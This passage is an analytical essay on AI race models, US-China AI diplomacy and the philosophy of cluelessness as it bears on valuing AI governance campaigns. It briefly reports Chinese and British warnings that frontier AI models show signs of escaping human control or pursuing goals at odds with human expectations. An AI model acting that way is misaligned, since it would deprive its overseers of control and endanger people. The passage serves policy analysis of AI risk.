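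The models assume that enmity, meaning how each government would feel about the other's victory, stays fixed. Hostility between the two governments has clearly changed, but a friendly summit may leave enmity in this sense unchanged. In the interview where he praised the agreement on military AI, Bessent also called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. It is unknown whether enmity in the models' sense has changed since 2025.

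Calculations that change one parameter and hold the others fixed can mislead, because one policy may affect several parameters. Suppose the United States leads by 0.3 and talks reduce China's enmity from 0.6 to 0.5. In the Oxford model with public information, the leader's safety level rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If a new chip control then widens the lead to 0.35 but returns enmity to 0.6, the safety level falls to 0.58. Anyone who compared that with the 0.5 from before the talks would wrongly conclude that the control had improved safety.

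The incident channel could help even if enmity never changes. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that either side could use it to warn the other promptly about a serious incident. Such warnings wouldn't have to reveal who was ahead, but they also wouldn't show whether either side had slowed down, information that an agreement to pace development would need.

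### A disaster both sides fear

Qing Yuan's essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion", and that this might threaten human survival. It adds that no country can handle such risks alone. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The journal's website, 求是网, repeated the warning eleven days later in a shorter article, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?").

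The warning is one sentence in a long essay that is mostly about slow international rulemaking and the interests of developing countries. Some readers think the warning expresses the journal's own view and doesn't signal a change of policy. Qing Yuan proposes that countries start by cooperating on less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief, and doesn't ask anyone to slow down. In a July article, Zhong Yan more explicitly called loss of control a real risk, but wrote that the answer was faster governance and certainly not a refusal to develop AI.

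There are other signs of concern in China besides the essay. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Anthropic's warnings about human extinction drew attention there and that policymakers were already preparing for some of the same risks. In Shenzhen, Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

Trump has been less consistent. After the Shenzhen meeting he said superintelligence "may be too super", but Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation. In September, shortly after the heads of the largest AI companies backed a slowdown, a hostile opinion piece in Common Dreams, *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), said he wanted unrestricted development and had called AI's critics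 "sick".

In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), published by the UK Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the proposal will test whether they will accept common rules on these subjects, which don't include a limit on the pace of development.

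Statements from both governments therefore give some support to the assumption of a shared disaster, but they differ on the cause. Zhong Yan blames the American preference for markets over safety, citing the attack on Hugging Face, while Bessent points to Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If both governments think the danger comes mainly from the other side, greater fear could speed them both up, through what Tan calls the saviour premium.

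The models that predict restraint, such as the one by Roussel and colleagues, also need a number for how bad each government considers a disaster compared with losing the race. That number can't be inferred from speeches. Actions that require a government to give something up would be better evidence, and the nearest example is the withdrawal of Anthropic's models. Even that is ambiguous, because the United States used export controls, which restrict who can have a technology, and let the models return within three weeks.

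## How race effects enter the value of governance advocacy

One way to value a campaign about AI is to multiply each change it would make to the race by that change's effect on the disaster risk, then add up the results:

value = −*p* × *D* × (Δ₁*r*₁ + Δ₂*r*₂ + …) + *E*

Here *p* is the chance that the campaign changes policy or opinion, and *D* is how bad a disaster would be. Each Δ is the change that the campaign would cause in one parameter, such as enmity, and each *r* is how much the disaster risk rises when that parameter rises by one unit. The minus sign is there because added risk lowers the campaign's value. *E* covers all effects outside the race, such as protecting consumers from faulty products by law, or delaying medical treatments by delaying AI.

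In the Oxford model with public information, two teams, a *µ* of 2 and an enmity of 0.6, the disaster risk is 27 per cent. Suppose a campaign has a 1-in-1,000 chance of raising *d*, the extra harm that both teams expect from a disaster, from 0 to 0.2, but success would also raise enmity to 0.65. Together, these changes would cut the risk by 2.4 percentage points, so the campaign is worth an expected reduction of about 24 in a million. If enmity stayed at 0.6, it would be worth 41 in a million.

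The formula adds the two effects separately, which gives 21 in a million instead of 24, because extra enmity matters less to teams that fear disaster more. For large changes, recalculating the risk with all the new values at once is better.

Judging a campaign by a single chance of success can also mislead, because a bill lowers the risk only if it passes, but the speeches made for it can increase enmity even if it fails. Suppose the bill would cut the risk by 2 percentage points and has a 5 per cent chance of passing, while the speeches have a 50 per cent chance of adding 0.1 points. The expected benefit is 0.1 points and the expected harm is 0.05, so the campaign is worthwhile. If the bill's chance of passing is only 2 per cent, the expected benefit falls to 0.04 points and the campaign does more harm than good. Race effects therefore count most against highly public campaigns that are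 unlikely to succeed.

### Which signs hold across models

Whether a change makes the race safer often depends on the model and its conditions.

| Change | Lowers the disaster risk in | Can raise it in |
|---|---|---|
| Less enmity | The Oxford model; Emery-Xu and colleagues; *Safety Not Guaranteed* | None of these models |
| More fear of disaster on both sides | The same three models | *Racing to Ruin*, if firms think disaster is already likely; Tan, if a developer trusts itself more than its rival |
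| Wider capability gap | The Oxford model and Emery-Xu and colleagues, with public information | *Safety Not Guaranteed*, if the laggard gambles; Jensen and colleagues, if the safety tax is low |
| Capabilities made public | The Oxford model, if *µ* and enmity are low; Emery-Xu and colleagues, if luck matters a lot | The same two models, between hostile rivals when small leads are decisive |
| Faster detection of what a rival is doing | *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | *Racing to Ruin*, at some levels of trust |
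| Fewer competitors | The Oxford model, in most races; Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | The Oxford model, in some fairly safe races with private information |
| More safety research | *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, if it raises the highest safe capability faster | *Safety Not Guaranteed*, if it persuades states to deploy systems they had held back |

Lower enmity is the only change that never raises the risk in any of the three models that include it, though it may leave the risk unchanged if the race is already safe. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, because the models use essentially the same payoffs. A model in which bitter rivals watched each other more closely might produce a different result.

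Fear of disaster slows a race almost as reliably. The exceptions depend on other beliefs, which campaigners can try to change by explaining that stopping would still help and that their own country's systems are as dangerous as its rival's.

### A control with no clear sign

Suppose an export control would widen the gap by 10 to 40 per cent and raise the rival's enmity by 0 to 50 per cent. Suppose also that a separate trust-building measure would lower enmity by 0 to 30 per cent and change nothing else. The table uses the Oxford model with public information, a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6.

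| Case | Gap | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Control, best case | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 30% |
| Control, worst case | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 63% |
| Trust-building, smallest effect | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Trust-building, largest effect | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 29% |

The control could lower the risk by 20 points if the gap grows by a larger proportion than enmity, or raise it by 13 if the gap grows by a smaller proportion. The trust-building measure can only lower the risk or leave it unchanged.

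Averaging doesn't settle whether the controls raise or lower the risk. If the gap and enmity both rise by 25 per cent, the middle of each range, the risk stays at 50 per cent. If every value in both ranges is equally likely, the average risk falls by about 0.7 percentage points. But if the range for enmity is narrowed to a rise of 25 to 50 per cent, with every value still equally likely, the average risk rises by about 4 points. Without a measurement of how the controls affect China's enmity, there is little basis for choosing between these averages.

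The trust-building measure clearly reduces risk only because it changes enmity alone. Governments often build trust through concessions, which can change other factors too. If a deal lowered enmity by 10 per cent but relaxed chip controls enough to narrow the gap by 20 per cent, the risk would rise to 56 per cent.

The ranges also allow some comparisons between versions of the same policy. Suppose the United States could pair the control with assurances that halved the resentment it caused without narrowing the gap. The control would then be at least as safe with the assurances as without them, for every combination of values in the two ranges. An official who can't tell whether to have a control at all could still tell that the version with assurances is better.

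### Simple and complex cluelessness

Philosophers have studied decisions like the one about the control under the name of cluelessness. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), separates a harmless kind from a troubling one. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people slightly, which changes who meets whom and which children they conceive. One of those children might have a murderous dictator among their descendants. But not helping her could just as easily have the same result, so these possibilities cancel out in expectation. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. (*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* replies that the distinction fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.)

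In complex cluelessness, we have specific reasons to expect one act to have better indirect effects, specific reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out mosquito nets. Saving children's lives may affect population size, and there are serious arguments both that this would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments are too different to cancel out the way the stories about the dictator do.

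A governance campaign can increase caution or haste in an AI race. These effects come from different mechanisms, with different evidence behind them, so a campaigner can't assume that they cancel out.

Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, assign numbers to a similar case from the philosopher Andreas Mogensen. A donor can pay for mosquito nets, worth 10 to a child who would otherwise get malaria, or grant a sick child's wish, worth 1. Future generations lose 100 if the world runs out of resources and gain 50 if it doesn't. The chance of running out is 30 per cent if the donor grants the wish, but anywhere from 30 to 80 per cent if the donor buys nets. The expected value is therefore 6 for granting the wish and anywhere from −60 to 15 for buying nets.

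The range from 30 to 80 per cent is an imprecise probability. This approach represents a person's beliefs with a set of probability functions that all fit the evidence, rather than with one probability for each event. In the version that Kollin and colleagues use, one option is better than another only if its expected value is at least as high under every function in the set and higher under at least one. By this test, neither donation is better than the other, and the export control is neither better nor worse than no control.

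This differs from a tie, where a small bonus for one option would make it the better choice. If the control also cut the risk by 1 point in some unrelated way, its effect would range from a 21-point reduction to a 12-point increase, and it would still be neither better nor worse than no control.

Greaves considers three rules for acting on such beliefs. The most liberal permits any option unless another has a higher expected value under every function, so it permits both the control and its absence. The strictest forbids an option if another has a higher expected value under even one function, so it forbids both. Under the third, it is indeterminate whether either is permitted, which Greaves thinks best explains why these choices feel uncomfortable.

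How often cluelessness arises depends on how wide the set of probabilities should be. Kollin and colleagues quote Greaves and William MacAskill, who doubt that any reasonable set includes a probability function on which work to reduce AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. Kollin and colleagues call this overconfident, because attempts to prevent a catastrophe can backfire. For example, reducing nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence, and publicity about a catastrophic risk might show malicious people how to do harm. Race effects are also a backfire risk, and they make the threshold of 0.001 lives less relevant because the number of lives saved might be below zero.

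### Whether bracketing removes race effects

Kollin and colleagues propose bracketing, a theory on which people should set aside the consequences they are clueless about and decide based on the rest. It seems to formalize the idea that if a campaign's race effects are too unclear to judge, its supporters can ignore them and consider only the safety effects.

But the theory divides consequences by location, which Kollin and colleagues define as particular beneficiaries or particular regions of space and time. In the donation case, we know which option is better for the child at risk of malaria and for the child with a wish, but not which is better for future generations. Setting future generations aside leaves a gain of 10 against a gain of 1, so the donor should buy nets.

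A campaign for a safety-testing law is different because its safety effect and its race effect fall on the same people. Suppose the law would lower everyone's chance of dying in an AI disaster by 2 percentage points, but the campaign for it would intensify the race and raise that chance by 0 to 5 points. Each person's risk would then change by anything from a 2-point fall to a 3-point rise. Bracketing sets aside every person for whom the total effect is unclear. Here that is everyone, so bracketing also sets aside the safety benefit that was the reason for the campaign.

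If bracketing allowed people to divide consequences by cause, they could use it to support any conclusion they liked. A supporter of the law could count the benefits of testing and ignore the effects on the race. An opponent could count only the enmity, arguing that the speeches would clearly raise it while nobody knows whether the law would work.

Bracketing can exclude race effects that happen at a different time from the benefits. Kollin and colleagues suggest that its units could be short episodes in people's lives, or regions of space and time. If the testing law prevented fraud by AI systems this year and affected the race only in the 2030s, bracketing would set aside the 2030s and favour the law. But it would favour the law for protecting consumers, which is not the purpose of most campaigns about catastrophic AI risk.

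Bracketing would also tend to favour other causes. A child who would otherwise die of malaria is clearly far better off with a net than with a campaign that has a small chance of changing the risk of an AI disaster by a few points in either direction. There may be no one who is clearly better off with the campaign. Kollin and colleagues conclude more generally that bracketing favours work with near-term benefits over work aimed at the far future.

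### Objections to bracketing

Bracketing has two versions. The bottom-up version sets aside each person for whom it is unclear which option is better, then adds up the effects on everyone else. The top-down version looks for the largest groups of people for whom the combined effect is clear, and picks an option if at least one of those groups supports it and none opposes it. Both recommend nets in the donation case. Neither can justify the safety-testing law in the example above, because everyone's risk rises or falls together and pooling people doesn't make the total any clearer.

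The versions differ when pooling does help. Suppose option A gives 1 to Ann and 10 to either Bob or Carol, depending on an event whose probability is completely unknown. Option B gives nothing to Ann and 20 to whichever of the other two would get nothing under A. The total is always 20 under B and 11 under A. But it is unclear which option is better for Bob or for Carol, so bottom-up bracketing counts only Ann and chooses A.

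Kollin and colleagues reject the bottom-up version for this reason. *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, a pseudonymous essay (Impartial Partially, 2026), defends it by arguing that reasons to help come from individual people. Ann has a clear complaint if we choose B, but neither Bob nor Carol has one if we choose A. This reply is hard to accept when an option is certain to produce almost twice as much benefit.

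Both versions can also rank options in a circle. In the next example, the probability of the event is again completely unknown.

| Option | Ann | Bob, if the event happens | Bob, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

It is unclear whether A or B is better for Bob, so A is preferable because it is better for Ann. B is preferable to C for the same reason. But C is preferable to A because, whatever happens, Bob gains more from C than Ann loses.

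Critics say that anyone with circular rankings can be led through a series of trades to something worse than what they started with. Kollin and colleagues answer that people should first rule out any plan that includes a step they can already see is worse in total, and then use bracketing only to choose among the remaining plans. They admit that this rule may go wrong when people could gather information before deciding. That is a serious gap for AI policy, where people can often research how a rival is likely to respond.

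The philosopher Brian Hedden has a more basic objection, which Kollin and colleagues also discuss. He argues that Bob's interests still provide reasons on both sides, even if nobody can weigh them to tell which option is better for him. Kollin and colleagues reply that this assumes a particular theory of how reasons combine, which is the point in dispute. Their own argument is mainly that bracketing gives the intuitive answer in cases like the donation, so it will not persuade people who don't share that intuition.

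It is also unclear what the units should be. An act today affects who is born later, so it is good for some future people and bad for others. Anthony DiGiovanni, one of the theory's four authors, doubts that its best-motivated versions will guide action at all, according to *Results*, Aldred and Tremlett's (2026) account of an essay competition on cluelessness. The problem is smaller for an AI disaster in the next few years, because most of the people who would die in it are already alive. But the safety effect and the race effect both change those people's prospects.

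### Using best guesses

Another response is to choose a number for every parameter and act on the total. Greaves says this may turn out to be the right response. Having a total lets a funder compare a campaign with other uses of the money, and it gives critics a specific estimate to dispute.

*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) objects that such numbers are arbitrary when the evidence favours none of them over many others, and that having to choose doesn't give us a reason to pick any particular option. In the export control example, some reasonable averages were positive and others negative. But the paper adds that people who trust best guesses should count as many indirect effects as possible. They therefore can't justify estimating how much a campaign would improve safety while leaving out its effect on the race.

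Magnus Vinding proposes a compromise in an essay that tied for second place in the competition. He suggests measuring how strongly the evidence favours an option, as well as asking whether it is better under every probability function. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. For the leader's safety level in the earlier example, the trust-building measure scores 1 and the control scores 0.2 when each is compared with doing nothing, so a policymaker could treat the control as weakly supported.

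The score depends on where someone sets the limits of the range. If the control could widen the gap by at most 20 per cent instead of 40, its score would be −0.14. Jesse Clifton, a competition judge and co-author of the bracketing theory, thinks these limits are too vague in practice for the method to give an answer.

### Preferring acts with a stable sign

A campaigner could also favour acts that help, or at least do no harm, in every plausible model. *A case for ignoring unawareness* (Crisford, 2026) defends a related rule of preferring simple and robust arguments when people know they must be missing some considerations. In the race models, this favours lowering enmity over widening the gap, and warning about accidents over warning about what a rival would do with powerful AI.

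DiGiovanni objects that people need a reason to believe that rules of this kind track an act's total consequences. The race models supply part of that reason by explaining why hostility leads to risk-taking. But their agreement about enmity is weaker evidence because they have payoffs in common, and they leave out the formula's last term, *E*. Talks that lowered enmity could still do harm outside the race, for example by leading one government to stay silent about another's abuses.

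Also, an effect with a stable sign can be large or small. A friendly seminar for officials may be certain to do no harm but achieve almost nothing, while a control with an uncertain sign might cut the risk by 20 points. Someone who always chose the seminar would be giving great weight to avoiding harm, which is a value judgement that can't be derived from the models.

Elliott Thornley's winning essay in the competition shows that some options can be ruled out even when it is unclear whether their effects are good or bad. The next table applies the argument to an export control, giving the change in disaster risk in percentage points.

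| Option | If controls work well | If controls backfire |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 |
| Full control | −20 | +13 |
| Weak control | −2 | +6 |
| 30 per cent chance of a full control | −6 | +3.9 |

The weak control is better than no control in one case and better than a full control in the other, so neither alternative beats it in both. But a lottery with a 30 per cent chance of a full control does. A policy that angers a rival without slowing it much is therefore a poor compromise, even for someone who has no idea whether controls work. Clifton calls the argument neat but notes that an option can pass this test by being best under one set of beliefs, even if it is terrible under others.

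### Suspending judgement

DiGiovanni concludes that people who want to do the most good for everyone have no justification for preferring any act to any other. DiGiovanni argues that preferring an act for its total consequences requires a reason to expect that a better-informed version of oneself would give it a higher expected value. People understand the long-run effects of their acts too coarsely to have such a reason, partly because there are possibilities they haven't thought of.

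On this view, even the trust-building measure has no clear value. It lowers the disaster risk in the model, but nobody can say how lower enmity would affect everything else that matters over the long run. The long-run effects of doing nothing are just as unclear, so the argument doesn't count for or against governance advocacy.

The conclusion is controversial. Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, points out that nobody knows how well someone must understand a decision before trusting a best guess. Greaves notes that governments face the same kind of uncertainty when they decide whether to go to war or raise taxes, and that most people accept some arbitrariness in everyday decisions without being paralysed. The competition drew 76 essays. Its judges, Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni, said that none had significantly changed their minds, but all three had already published on cluelessness.

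DiGiovanni accepts that other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide decisions when someone suspends judgement about total consequences. For example, a campaigner who has no idea whether a campaign will make the AI race safer can still refuse to exaggerate China's progress to win support.
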